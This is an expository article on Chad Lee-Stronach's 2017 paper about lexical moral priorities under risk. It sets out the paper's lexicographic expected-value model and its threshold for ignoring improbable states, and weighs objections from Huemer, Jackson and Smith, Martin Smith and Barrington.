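# Chad Lee-Stronach's "Moral Priorities under Risk"

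## Lexical priority and the objection from risk

*Moral Priorities under Risk* (2017) is a paper in moral philosophy and decision theory by Chad Lee-Stronach. It concerns the view that some moral considerations take priority over others, however much of the lesser ones must be given up, and whether a person who holds that view can act sensibly when she does not know how her choices will turn out. The running example is a public official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving vehicles slightly. Surveys show that a higher limit would please passengers, but it would bring no other substantial benefit. There is some evidence that it would kill pedestrians, because they may misjudge the speed of such quiet vehicles. The official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death. Her difficulty is that she does not know whether the higher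 limit will kill anyone, and her belief is about deaths rather than risks of death.

Lee-Stronach wrote the paper as a doctoral student at the Australian National University, where Seth Lazar and Alan Hájek supervised him. He has been an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston since 2020, according to his curriculum vitae (2025). The *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* accepted the paper and published it online in December 2017, then printed it in volume 48 (2018), pages 793–811. A nearly identical version is a chapter of his thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), which defends a wider family of moral theories against the same objection.

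### Priority, great weight and prohibition

One moral consideration has lexical priority over another when no amount of the lesser can justify giving up the higher. The lesser consideration still counts, but only to break ties. If two speed limits were equally safe, for example, the official ought to pick the one passengers prefer. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

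Philosophers have proposed many such orderings. In John Rawls's theory of justice, as Michael Huemer summarises it on his blog Fake Nous, a state may not infringe personal liberties to produce any amount of wealth, though Lee-Stronach notes that Rawls took lexical priorities to be only a useful approximation. Ronald Dworkin held that benefits to society never justify infringing an individual's rights. The standard example in the recent literature is that taking one innocent life is worse than giving any number of people a mild headache. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this obviously true and that Alastair Norcross argued against it. A lexical priority doesn't have to involve rights or duties. On the usual reading, John Stuart Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above any quantity of merely sensory ones, and Huemer (2010),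 in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, counts that as a lexical priority too.

Giving something lexical priority differs from giving it great weight. Suppose the official thought one death as bad as the disappointment of ten million passengers. Then the disappointment of eleven million would outweigh a death, and she would have to accept a death to prevent it. Huemer recommends this kind of moderate theory, partly because it handles risk easily. If the certainty of a violation gives a reason of finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of a violation gives a reason of weight *p* × *W*. In this example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death weighs as much as the disappointment of ten thousand passengers. But the moderate theory cannot accommodate the official's actual conviction that the number of passengers makes no difference.

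Absolutism, in the strict sense, is the view that some kinds of action are always prohibited, whatever the alternatives. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, included the last clause in their definition because almost every theory would otherwise count as absolutist. Even a utilitarian absolutely prohibits failing to maximise utility. Strict absolutism differs from lexical priority when every option is bad. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach imagines a doctor with two drugs. One might cure the patient but is so dangerous that she would normally never use it, and the other is certain to kill. A strict absolutist who has ruled out the dangerous drug must not use it even here. A doctor who gives the patient's survival lexical priority compares the two drugs and uses the one that might save the patient.

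Writers do not distinguish consistently between "absolutism" and "lexical priority". Huemer treats absolutism as one species of lexical priority, while Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use "moral absolutism" to mean lexical priority. Writers also dispute who is exposed to the objection from risk. Critics usually name Kant, Elizabeth Anscombe and Robert Nozick as absolutists, but Lee-Stronach argues that all three are better read as priority theorists. Kant wrote that when grounds of obligation conflict, the stronger one prevails, which involves comparing them. Anscombe called the bombing of Nagasaki murder partly because the Japanese were willing to negotiate, so better options existed. These are charitable readings, and Lee-Stronach concedes that his treatment of Kant is not definitive. But the defence of lexical priority depends little on them, since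 the official's own view is plainly comparative. In a later article, *Morality, Uncertainty*, he proposes that the critics' true target is views like hers, which forbid trade-offs between kinds of consideration.

### How likely must a violation be?

When outcomes are certain, the official's priority determines what she should do. It does not by itself determine what she should do under risk, where the possible outcomes have known or estimated probabilities. Jackson and Smith raise this problem with the case of a skier who is endangering several other people's lives, perhaps deliberately and perhaps not. If killing the skier is absolutely wrong when the threat is unintended, we need to know how sure one must be that it is intended before one may shoot.

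Any answer must set the probability at which the priority takes effect, and the critics object to every possible threshold. Suppose that any probability above zero is enough. Almost any action has some chance of breaking a promise that the agent has forgotten, so a person who put promises first could do nothing. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent, but on this threshold no court could punish anyone, because no court is ever certain of guilt. Huemer finds the same problem when the higher consideration is something to promote rather than avoid. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. But training and paying almost anyone to make art has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, and there are plenty of people to train. All charitable money would then go to art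 and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

If the priority instead applies only when a violation is certain, the absurd demands disappear, but the priority almost never applies because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to apply it above some threshold of risk, say a five per cent chance of convicting an innocent person. Jackson and Smith reject thresholds, as does Huemer, because two risks may each fall below the threshold but together exceed it.

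Huemer argues that we cannot avoid the objection by giving priority only to matters on which an agent can be certain, such as our own intentions. This restriction would help a bomber pilot who does not know whether civilians will die but knows that he does not intend to kill any. A rule against intentionally harming the innocent would not paralyse him, even if it tolerated no risk of a breach. Huemer replies first that people may have unconscious intentions, although a rule that covered only conscious ones would avoid this problem. His second and more serious reply is that the pilot may intend to harm a particular person while being unsure whether that person is innocent, so we must still decide how probable innocence must be for the rule to apply. The second reply seems right. It shows that the priorities people care about are exposed to risk, since they concern lives, innocence and other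 facts about the world, though it does not show that every conceivable priority is.

Huemer thinks we can avoid the difficulty by adopting a moderate theory, in which a prohibition on murder or lying gives way once enough good is at stake. According to Lee-Stronach, Jackson and Smith argue in their chapter *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016) that moderate theories face the difficulty too. If they are correct, rejecting lexical priority would not be enough to remove it.

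### Infinite disvalue and the Permissiveness Problem

Lee-Stronach's paper considers this critique in its decision-theoretic form. A decision problem consists of the agent's options, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state given each option, and the value of each option's outcome in each state. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The agent ought to choose an option with the highest expected value.

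The official can raise the limit or keep it, and pedestrians may be careless or careful when they cross. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that keeping the limit is worth 0 whatever pedestrians do, while raising it is worth 10 if they are careful and −50 if they are careless. If the chance that they are careless is 0.1, the expected value of raising the limit is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and she should raise it. If the chance is 0.2, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, and she should keep it. But if the chance stays at 0.2 and the passengers' satisfaction doubles from 10 to 20, the expected value is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−50) = 6, and she should raise it.

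That last step is the trade she refuses to make, and the critics' argument starts from it. Their first premise is that expected value theory is the right way to extend a moral theory to risky choices. They then argue that, to give avoiding a death priority over satisfying passengers, such a theory must assign a death infinite disvalue, −∞. If the disvalue were finite and each satisfied passenger added the same amount of value, a large enough crowd of passengers would outweigh the death. Infinite disvalue works as intended if keeping the limit is perfectly safe. Raising it then scores −∞, keeping it scores 0, and no number of passengers can change the result.

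The trouble begins with a fact of arithmetic and a fact about the world. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, and adding a finite benefit leaves it infinite. And practically every option has some positive probability of ending in a death. Lee-Stronach supposes that the official receives two reports. One suggests that a higher limit may greatly increase pedestrian deaths, and the other that keeping the present limit may also increase them, though by less. Writing *p* for the probability of carelessness, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the finite values of the outcomes in which nobody dies, he sets out her position like this:

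| Option | Careless (*p*) | Careful (1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the speed limit | −∞ | *f*₁ | −∞ |
| Keep the speed limit | −∞ | *f*₂ | −∞ |

The value of *p* may differ between the two rows, since the speed limit may affect how pedestrians behave, but this cannot make the scores differ, because a 30 per cent chance of disaster and a 1 per cent chance both score −∞. In Martin Smith's medical version, a doctor can treat a fatal disease with any of three medicines, which have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 probability of killing the patient. She should obviously use the last, but on the infinite-value model all three are equally good, and no better than a poison that is certain to kill.

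Several writers, among them Sven Ove Hansson, have called a difficulty of this kind the Paralysis Problem. On their account, a person who may never risk violating a priority is prohibited from doing anything she could do. Lee-Stronach thinks this misdescribes what the model implies. Expected value theory sets no minimum score for a permissible option. It permits whichever option scores highest, and if several tie for highest, it permits them all. So if violating a priority has infinite disvalue and no option is perfectly safe, every option is equally permissible. He calls this the Permissiveness Problem, and Martin Smith agrees with the diagnosis. Adding a rule against any option that scores −∞ would bring back paralysis, but expected value theory does not imply such a rule. The objection remains just as serious, because a theory that was supposed to protect pedestrians above all else now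 gives the official no reason to prefer the safer limit.

### A ranking without distances

Lee-Stronach accepts the critics' use of expected value theory and agrees that the table gives an absurd result, but he denies that the −∞ belongs there. A person who holds that public safety has lexical priority over passenger satisfaction is committed to choosing safety over any amount of satisfaction. She is not committed to any view about how much more safety matters, just as the finishing order of a race shows who beat whom but not their times. Infinite disvalue is one way to represent her ranking in numbers, but a bad one, because it overwhelms every other figure in the sum and so gives large and small risks the same result.

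This is persuasive as a diagnosis. The official's conviction plainly does not include the claim that a 30 per cent chance of a death is no worse than a 1 per cent chance, so that implication comes from the model. But the reply is incomplete. Expected value theory needs numbers whose differences are meaningful, and a ranking alone does not supply them. The critics also had a real argument for infinite disvalue, since no finite disvalue is large enough on a single scale where every additional satisfied passenger counts for the same amount. A defender of lexical priority therefore has to give up either the single scale or the equal amounts. Lee-Stronach gives up the single scale in this paper and scores each option with a ranked list of values, while the joint article with Lazar gives up the equal amounts.

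Two further objections do not depend on infinite values. The Risk Problem is that even a negligible chance of violating a priority rules out an otherwise acceptable option. The Agglomeration Problem is that a theory gives one verdict when risks or acts are judged separately and a conflicting verdict when they are judged together.

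## Ranked values and the neglect of very small risks

Lee-Stronach's first repair gives each outcome two scores instead of one, *v*₁ for public safety and *v*₂ for passenger satisfaction. Both are ordinary finite numbers. The official works out the expected value of each score separately, which gives every option a pair of expected values (EV₁, EV₂), called its lexicographic expected value. She then compares the pairs in dictionary order. Option A is better than option B if EV₁(A) > EV₁(B), or if EV₁(A) = EV₁(B) and EV₂(A) > EV₂(B). If both entries tie, she may choose either option. A theory with more than two ranks uses a longer list.

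In his example the chance that pedestrians are careless is 0.05 whichever limit she chooses. The scores are more or less arbitrary:

| Option | Careless (0.05) | Careful (0.95) | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the speed limit | (−1000, 1) | (0, 1) | (−50, 1) |
| Keep the speed limit | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.1, −1) |

The safety entries come from 0.05 × −1000 = −50 and 0.05 × −2 = −0.1. Keeping the limit is better on safety, so the official never considers the satisfaction scores, and she would make the same choice if the satisfaction score of 1 were a billion. This solves the Permissiveness Problem, because one option is uniquely best even though both might kill someone. It also removes a smaller defect that Martin Smith points out in the infinite-value model. If one death has infinite disvalue, two deaths cannot be worse, but on a finite safety scale one death can score −1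 and two deaths −2.

Smith traces the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who raised the possibility in 1947, and to Melvin Hausner, who developed it in 1954. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that a single finite scale can represent a person's preferences among gambles if those preferences obey certain axioms. Lexicographic expected value drops one of these axioms, continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that there be some probability *p* at which a gamble that yields A with probability *p*, and otherwise C, is exactly as good as getting B for certain.

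The official's ranking has no such *p*. Let A be happier passengers and no deaths (0, 1), B the present level of satisfaction and no deaths (0, 0), and C a death (−1, 0). If *p* is 1, the gamble is A, which is better than B. If *p* is even slightly below 1, the gamble's safety entry is negative, so the gamble is worse than B. The two are never equal. The official intends this, because a probability that made them equal would mean that some gain in satisfaction could make up for a risk of death.

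Defenders of continuity reply that we accept such trade-offs all the time. Steele and Stefánsson, whom Smith quotes, observe that many people say they would refuse a gamble between losing their life and winning $10, whatever the odds, but would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Anyone who rejects continuity and still crosses streets needs a reason to ignore the risk of being run over, and Lee-Stronach tries to supply one with his second repair.

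### Is the difference in value still infinite?

The calculation no longer contains an infinite number, but Lee-Stronach writes in the third chapter of his thesis that the lexicographic model "effectively posits an infinite value difference" between higher and lower considerations. This is true in the sense that no number of satisfied passengers adds up to even the smallest amount of safety. But the official can now compare one risk of death with another, because safety has its own finite scale.

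Smith interprets the pairs differently. In his view, a headache matters morally only once the agent has taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, so a death cannot be compared directly with a headache, even as infinitely many times as bad. The formal rule does not quite fit this interpretation. If two options are equally likely to kill, the rule ranks them by headaches, even when both are reckless. But the interpretation has an advantage when risks are very small. A person can take appropriate precautions without eliminating every risk, so Smith can say that the headache counts even though some risk of death remains. If the difference in value is infinite, it is hard to see how any remaining risk of death could fail to outweigh every headache.

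### How a negligible risk decides the matter

The Risk Problem is that the lexicographic rule by itself makes no allowance for small risks. Lee-Stronach illustrates it by changing the probabilities. Suppose the chance that pedestrians are careless is 0.001 if the limit is raised, but 0.45 if it is kept, because the present limit encourages complacency. With the same scores as before, raising the limit has a safety value of 0.001 × −1000 = −1, and keeping it has a safety value of 0.45 × −2 = −0.9. The official must therefore keep the limit, even though this makes carelessness 450 times as likely.

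This example is not ideal. The unlikely outcome is 500 times as bad as the likely one, so an official who cared only about safety would reach the same verdict without appealing to lexical priority. The problem is easier to see when the risk is weighed only against a lower-ranked benefit. Suppose that raising the limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a single death and would delight the passengers, while keeping it is safe and changes nothing. The pairs are (−0.000001, 1000) for raising the limit and (0, 0) for keeping it. The official must keep the limit, however large a number replaces the 1000.

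In Smith's everyday version, a friend has a headache, and a short drive to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 0.00000001 probability of killing someone. Driving scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so the friend must go without. Using finite scores doesn't prevent this. Two options seldom carry exactly the same risk of death, so under the lexicographic rule the lesser consideration would almost never count.

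### Dropping improbable states

Expected value theory ranks options once someone has described the decision problem, but it does not settle which possible states belong in the description. Lee-Stronach therefore adds a rule for leaving some of them out. If the threshold is 1:99, the decision-maker drops, for each option, any state that is less than one ninety-ninth as probable as the most probable one. She then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, keeping their proportions, and applies the lexicographic rule to the reduced problem.

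In his example, the odds of careless to careful behaviour under a higher limit are 0.001 to 0.999. She drops carelessness for that option, and its expected values become (0, 1). Under the present limit the odds are 0.45 to 0.55, so carelessness stays and the expected values remain (−0.9, −1). She should now raise the limit, again on grounds of safety alone. In the one-in-a-million case, dropping the risk changes the pairs to (0, 1000) and (0, 0). The options then tie on safety, so the passengers' satisfaction decides between them, and she may give the passengers what they want.

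Patrick Hawley had already defended absolutism with a fixed threshold, which excludes any state below a certain probability. A fixed threshold can exclude every state when there are many unlikely ones. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, each ticket has a 0.001 chance of winning, so a threshold of 0.01 would exclude every possible winner. An odds-based threshold, which compares each state with the most probable one, excludes none of them because all are equally probable. It never excludes the most probable state, so the official can never rule out everything. Lee-Stronach takes this feature from Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly, who devised a rule of this kind for deciding when a proposition is probable enough to accept. Their rule also keeps changes in belief consistent with standard Bayesian updating on new evidence. The rule's results still depend on how finely the official divides up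 the states.

### Why this threshold?

Jackson and Smith doubted that there was any principled way to choose a threshold. Lee-Stronach replies that the critics expect one threshold to hold in all circumstances, and that no one needs such a threshold. On his account, the right threshold in a given context is the one that would maximise expected moral value if the agent followed it as a rule. An official who carefully considered every dubious conspiracy theory would be unlikely to make accurate and timely decisions about public safety. How much she should ignore depends on the stakes, the quality of her information, her ability to weigh evidence and the time she has. She chooses the threshold for the sake of safety, and considers passengers only if two thresholds serve safety equally well. She is then required, not merely permitted, to ignore whatever falls below it.

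Lee-Stronach argues that a strict absolutist could not argue this way, because prohibitions do not come in degrees and so leave nothing to maximise. A lexical priority allows trade-offs within a rank, so the official may accept a little danger on some occasions to secure more safety overall. His own example needs this defence, because the threshold led her to raise the limit even though raising it had the worse safety score, −1 against −0.9, before she dropped the 0.001 chance.

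The argument gives a busy official good reason not to search for remote dangers, but less reason to ignore a danger she has already measured. In the one-in-a-million case, she already has the figure and can use it without further effort. If she ignores it, the expected safety value of her choice is −0.000001, and if she uses it, the value is 0. Since safety comes first in the choice of rules, the best rule seems to be to ignore remote possibilities that take much effort to assess but count those she has already assessed. That rule would still forbid the higher limit. Lee-Stronach could answer that people cannot follow such a fine-grained rule reliably, and he notes in his introduction that we tend to overweight small probabilities. But he would need evidence about how officials actually behave to support this answer.

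The case for neglecting very small risks also depends on human limitations. An agent who could handle the smallest probabilities without error or delay would have no reason to drop any of them, and the Risk Problem would return. In the thesis, Lee-Stronach concedes that this is a limitation of the lexicographic approach. Oddly, an official with better data and faster computers could be obliged to refuse a benefit that a less well-equipped official may accept, even though the roads, passengers and dangers are the same.

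### Discounting inside the decision rule

Smith argues that even an ideal agent has reason to ignore tiny risks. If she treats the drive to the pharmacy as a matter of life and death, she loses sight of the value of relieving her friend's headache. Attending to every risk can therefore hide something that matters, as well as take time. This is a better answer to the ideal agent than Lee-Stronach's because it does not rely on anyone's weaknesses. But it assumes Smith's view that lesser values count once the agent has taken appropriate precautions. A critic who thinks the headache should not count when there is any avoidable risk of death will not accept that a 0.00000001 risk is compatible with appropriate precautions. The answer also leaves open where to put the threshold, which Smith agrees may vary with the stakes and the time available.

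Smith also discounts later than Lee-Stronach's official, who removes improbable states before she builds her model of the decision. Smith keeps every outcome in the model, with its full probability, and leaves out the improbable ones only when he calculates expected values. He uses the term "de minimis risk" for a risk that an agent may legitimately ignore. If the threshold is 0.00000002, the risk of the drive falls below it, so driving scores (0, 0) and beats leaving the friend with a headache, which scores (0, −1). Smith needs to show only that the agent may drive, and he leaves open whether she may also count the tiny risk and stay at home.

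In a single decision the two procedures may well agree, as Smith acknowledges, but they differ when the agent learns something. Suppose that an act has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and that the threshold is 0.001. The agent ignores the least likely outcome, then discovers that the most likely one will not happen. After rescaling, the remaining probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01. The outcome she ignored now has a probability ten times the threshold, so it should count. She can see this if she kept the original probabilities, but not if she set that outcome's probability to zero, because ordinary updating cannot raise a probability of zero.

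Lee-Stronach could say that the official should return to her full evidence and build a new model whenever she learns something important. That would work, but she would need to keep a record of the probabilities she had left out. Smith's procedure makes this record part of the theory, so it seems preferable.

### Differences between ignored risks

Barrington (2022), in the master's thesis *Deontological decision theory*, objects to ignoring improbable states at all, and moving the discounting inside the rule does not answer his objections. He imagines a clinician who may disregard any risk of death below one in 500,000. An ordinary dose of vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Mixing in a chemical turns the dose pink and makes it a hundred times deadlier, raising the risk to one in a million. Both risks are below the threshold, so the clinician has no reason to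 prefer the ordinary dose, even though choosing it would sacrifice nothing.

Neglecting very small risks also means ignoring the size of the harm. Suppose two cars are equally unlikely to crash, but one would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it did. Ranked scores, unlike infinite disvalue, can represent killing billions as worse than killing one person. But this does not help a driver who has already excluded the possibility of a crash from the decision.

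Lee-Stronach's threshold varies with the stakes, so he might lower it in such cases. Barrington argues that adjusting the threshold to fit the options creates a new problem. Suppose the clinician sets it at one in 50 million. She counts the risk of the pink dose, ignores the risk of the ordinary dose, and prefers the ordinary dose to no vaccination. Then a blue vaccine with a one-in-a-billion risk becomes available. To rank blue as safer than the ordinary dose, she must lower the threshold until the ordinary dose's risk counts. But then she ranks no vaccination above the ordinary dose, so the new option has reversed her ranking of the two old ones. Barrington uses infinite disvalue in this example, but the reversal also happens with ranked values. If a successful vaccination is worth 10 on the lesser scale, counting the ordinary dose's risk changes its value from (0, 10) to (−0.00000001,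 10), while no vaccination stays at (0, 0).

A simpler remedy is to let the ignored risks break any remaining ties. The clinician would then choose the ordinary dose, and the driver would choose the ordinary car. But this works only when there is a tie, and a small difference can prevent one. If the nuclear car had slightly more comfortable seats, the driver would choose it.

Ignoring a state can also lead to bad choices about things that have little to do with the original duty. In another of Barrington's cases, you have promised not to play the trumpet while your housemate is at home. The chance that he is home tonight is 1 in 365, which is below the threshold of 1 in 350, so you may ignore that state and play. A rich friend then offers to pay you $1 billion if your housemate is home, in return for one cent if he is not. Because you are ignoring the state in which he is home, you see only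 a certain loss of one cent and decline the bet. If you restore that state to take the bet, you may no longer play the trumpet.

This objection counts against Lee-Stronach's procedure as he states it, because his official removes a state from the whole decision problem. A defender of lexical priority could drop the state only when calculating the higher value and use the full probabilities for everything else. You could then play the trumpet and take the bet. Barrington prefers to exclude acts rather than states. On his theory, Filtered Maximization, an agent first rules out any act that is too likely to seriously violate a duty, then picks the remaining act with the highest ordinary expected value. That gives the right answer about the pink dose, since a death still counts in the final sum. But among the remaining acts, enough passenger satisfaction can outweigh a small risk of death, which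 is closer to the critics' position than the official would accept.

Dropping improbable states also fails to solve part of the Risk Problem, because it helps only when the risks themselves are small. Two large risks may differ by a tiny amount. Suppose that carelessness has a safety score of −2 under either limit, and that its probability is 5 per cent if the official keeps the limit and 5.0001 per cent if she raises it. If the threshold for dropping a state is odds of 1:99, neither risk is small enough to drop. The safety values are −0.1 and −0.100002, so she must keep the limit, however many passengers would benefit from raising it. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) raises this kind of objection to a group of discounting theories, including Lee-Stronach's, and proposes rounding the expected values for the higher consideration so that two nearly equal risks would usually count as tied.

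## Judging risks separately or together

Jackson and Smith object that small risks can add up past a threshold. Lee-Stronach illustrates this in his thesis with a doctor who believes that she must never harm a patient. One of two drugs will cure her patient and the other will do harm, but she cannot be certain which is which, so she gives a treatment only if the chance of harm is below a threshold of, say, 5 per cent. Then a second patient arrives with the same symptoms. If the better drug has an independent 4 per cent chance of harming each patient, she ought to treat each one when she judges them separately. But the chance that she harms at least one of them is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784, or nearly 8 per cent, so she ought not to treat both.

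Each patient, however, faces only a 4 per cent risk. In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty, a Reply to Jackson and Smith*, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008) defend the threshold for theories that base a prohibition on what an individual is entitled to object to. A 4 per cent risk is too small for either patient to object to, and nobody faces the combined 8 per cent risk. The doctor may therefore treat both, which seems the right answer.

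Lee-Stronach objects that this reply works only if the doctor owes her duty to these particular people. If she instead has a duty not to harm any patient, whoever that is, the relevant risk is the chance that she harms someone, which is above the threshold. The difficulty remains even if her duties are to particular people. He imagines a third patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs its own drug. If each drug has a 4 per cent chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one of them harms the patient is about 11.5 per cent, and a single person bears all of that risk. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could answer that the patient may object to the total risk of her treatment. They would then have to decide which treatments' risks to combine, and Lee-Stronach suspects that any such decision would be ad hoc.

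Patrick Hawley's defence of absolutism uses a threshold in a different way. The doctor first eliminates every option that is too likely to breach a prohibition, then chooses from the rest. With two patients, she would rule out treating both and treat only one. Lee-Stronach replies that treating only one may not be an option, and he adds a case in which the rule eliminates everything. Thirty patients need treatment, and each is 90 per cent likely to respond to drug A and 10 per cent likely to respond to drug B. The threshold is lenient and rules out only acts that are more than 95 per cent likely to breach a prohibition. If the doctor gives everyone drug A, the chance that she harms nobody is only 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, so she must eliminate that option. Giving everyone drug B is worse. A mixture would give some patients the drug that is more likely to harm them, which she also believes is always wrong.

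A doctor who gave avoiding harm lexical priority would have no trouble choosing drug A, because she would expect it to harm three of the thirty patients and drug B to harm twenty-seven. Lee-Stronach's official makes the same kind of comparison and doesn't use a threshold to prohibit anything. But she uses one to decide which states of the world to ignore, so she still faces the Agglomeration Problem.

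### Dividing the week

In Lee-Stronach's conjunctive version of the problem, pedestrians may be careless on weekdays, at weekends, or both. The official might find each kind of carelessness probable enough to consider, but the combination improbable enough to ignore.

He answers that she has described the states badly. "Careless on weekdays" and "careless at weekends" can both be true of the same week, but a decision problem needs states of which exactly one will be true. There are four such states here. The probabilities below and in the next example are only illustrative, and the cut-off is 1:9.

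| State | Probability | After dropping improbable states |
|---|---|---|
| Careful all week | 0.04 | dropped |
| Careless on weekdays only | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Careless at weekends only | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Careless all week | 0.04 | dropped |

One ninth of 0.46 is about 0.051, so the official drops the two states that each have a probability of 0.04. The other two probabilities add up to 0.92, and dividing each by that total gives 0.5. She now expects carelessness in one part of the week but not in both. The chance of carelessness on weekdays was 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.5 before she dropped anything and is still 0.5, and the same is true of weekends. She can therefore take each risk seriously and ignore the combination without contradicting herself.

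This answer rebuts the charge of inconsistency. She may still lose something important by ignoring the combination, for example if a whole week of accidents would overwhelm the hospitals, but that is a general problem with ignoring improbable disasters.

The disjunctive version is harder. Suppose pedestrians will be careful all week with probability 0.984, careless only on weekdays with probability 0.008, and careless only at weekends with probability 0.008. The cut-off is now 1:99, and 0.984/99 is about 0.0099. The official drops each careless state because 0.008 is below this figure. But if she merges them into a single state, "careless at some time in the week", its probability is 0.016 and she must keep it. Both descriptions are acceptable, since each lists states of which exactly one will be true.

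Her decision depends on which description she uses. Suppose that carelessness at either time would cause one death, with a safety score of −1, and that keeping the present limit is perfectly safe. If she uses three states, she sees no danger in the higher limit and raises it to please the passengers. If she uses two states, raising it has an expected safety value of −0.016, and she must keep the present limit however many passengers would benefit.

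Lee-Stronach answers that the background moral theory must say whether identified risk (the risk to a particular person) or unidentified risk (the risk that someone or other will be harmed) matters. If different people cross the road on weekdays and at weekends, an official concerned with identified risk may consider the two groups separately. If she is concerned with the risk that somebody or other will die, she should merge the careless states.

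It is fair to leave some questions to the moral theory, which also has to supply the rankings and the scores. But expected value theory without a threshold does not need an answer about how to group states. Merging two states does not change an expected value, provided that the merged state gets the probability-weighted average of their scores. The question arises only because the threshold makes the official's choice depend on how she groups the states.

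Both answers cause problems for her. Suppose the higher limit exposes each of a million pedestrians to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. If only identified risk matters, she may ignore every one of these risks, even though she should expect one death and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. If unidentified risk matters, she must consider how likely it is that anyone will die on the roads. In a large city, a death is close to certain under any speed limit, so she can never ignore this risk, and the slightest difference in danger between two limits will again override the passengers' interests. Her conviction that no amount of satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death seems to be about pedestrians in general and so to commit her to the stricter answer.

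The distinction also leaves some cases undecided. A pedestrian who crosses the road every day faces a weekday risk and a weekend risk. Both are risks to the same identified person, so the distinction doesn't settle whether the official should add them. Lee-Stronach makes the same objection to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch with his case of the patient who has three conditions. In his thesis he compares their strategy to a game of "Whack-A-Mole", in which a theory keeps taking on new moral commitments to escape a problem in its structure. His own appeal to identified and unidentified risk seems open to the same criticism.

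### One poisoned pill

A case from Martin Smith isolates the difficulty, because only one person is at risk and only one thing can go wrong. Your friend has a headache, and you have ten million pills that look exactly alike. One is a deadly poison and the rest are painkillers. May you give your friend a pill at random?

Under Lee-Stronach's rule, you drop any outcome that is much less probable than the most probable one, here with a cut-off of 1:99. If you list the outcomes pill by pill, all ten million are equally probable, so you drop none. The chance of poisoning your friend then counts, and since life has priority over headaches, you must not hand over a pill. But if you list only two outcomes, "poisoned" and "safe", the odds are one to 9,999,999, so you drop the poisoned outcome and may hand over a pill. In the divided week, the official ignored the danger when using the finer description,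 whereas here you must consider the danger if you use the finer one. A general preference for fine or coarse descriptions would therefore not reliably favour caution.

Asking whether identified or unidentified risk matters doesn't help, because the risk is to your friend on either description. Lee-Stronach could require the description that seems most natural, perhaps "poisoned" or "safe". He would then need a reason why that description is correct, beyond its giving a convenient answer.

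Smith himself uses the pills mainly against a fixed threshold, which he sets at one in five million. If the outcomes are listed pill by pill, each one, safe or not, has a chance of one in ten million and falls below the threshold, like the tickets in the thousand-ticket lottery. No outcomes are left for calculating an expected value, so the theory gives no answer. Smith calls this the threat of collapse. The same can happen with other acts, because given enough detail about how an act might turn out, one can divide its outcomes until each falls below any fixed threshold.

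Merging equally bad outcomes would prevent the collapse in the original case, but Smith shows that this policy has absurd results. Suppose the pile contains ten poisoned pills, each of which would kill one person. The outcomes are equally bad, so you merge them. Their combined chance of one in a million is too large to ignore, so you must not hand over a pill. Now suppose instead that the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten. The outcomes are no longer equally bad, so you list them separately. Each has a chance of one in ten million, so you may ignore them all and hand over a pill, even though the pile is now deadlier.

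Lee-Stronach's odds-based threshold does prevent collapse, as Smith acknowledges, because the most probable outcome always survives, but it does not settle which outcome that is. Smith proves that, given enough possible detail, one can keep any chosen outcome whole and divide all the others until they are too improbable to count beside it. In the earlier example of the pile with one poisoned pill, you could divide the handing over of each safe pill into a hundred equally probable outcomes, according to the exact moment you pick it up, and leave the poisoned pill undivided. Poisoning your friend would then be the most probable single outcome, and each of the others would be one hundredth as probable. With a cut-off of 1:99, you would drop every safe outcome and conclude that any pill you hand over will be fatal. Nobody would describe the choice this way, but nothing in the odds-based rule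 forbids it.

### Risk as abnormality

Smith concludes that probability is the wrong measure for deciding which risks to ignore, because dividing an outcome into more specific ones also divides its probability among them. Suppose you spend an hour without protection among people with a contagious disease and have an 80 per cent chance of catching it. The chance that you catch it in any particular second is tiny, but someone who ignored the risk in each of the 3,600 seconds for that reason would have ignored the whole risk.

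He proposes to measure risk for this purpose by how abnormal an outcome would be, and he calls this normic risk. An outcome is abnormal if it would require a special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car killed someone on a short drive, there would have to be such an explanation, for example that the driver lost consciousness or that somebody had tampered with the brakes. If you pick a pill at random and it turns out to be the poisoned one, no special explanation is needed. The drive therefore has a low normic risk and the pill a high one, even though both have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a death.

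Formally, each outcome gets a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for entirely normal outcomes. The agent ignores outcomes above some chosen degree, rescales the ordinary probabilities of the rest, and uses them to calculate ranked expected values. "X or Y" is as abnormal as whichever of X and Y is less abnormal, because explaining either one is enough to explain why "X or Y" is true. Some outcome of every act must therefore have degree 0, which rules out collapse. In the pill case, all the outcomes are equally normal, so they all have degree 0 and the agent can't ignore the poisoned one, however the agent divides them.

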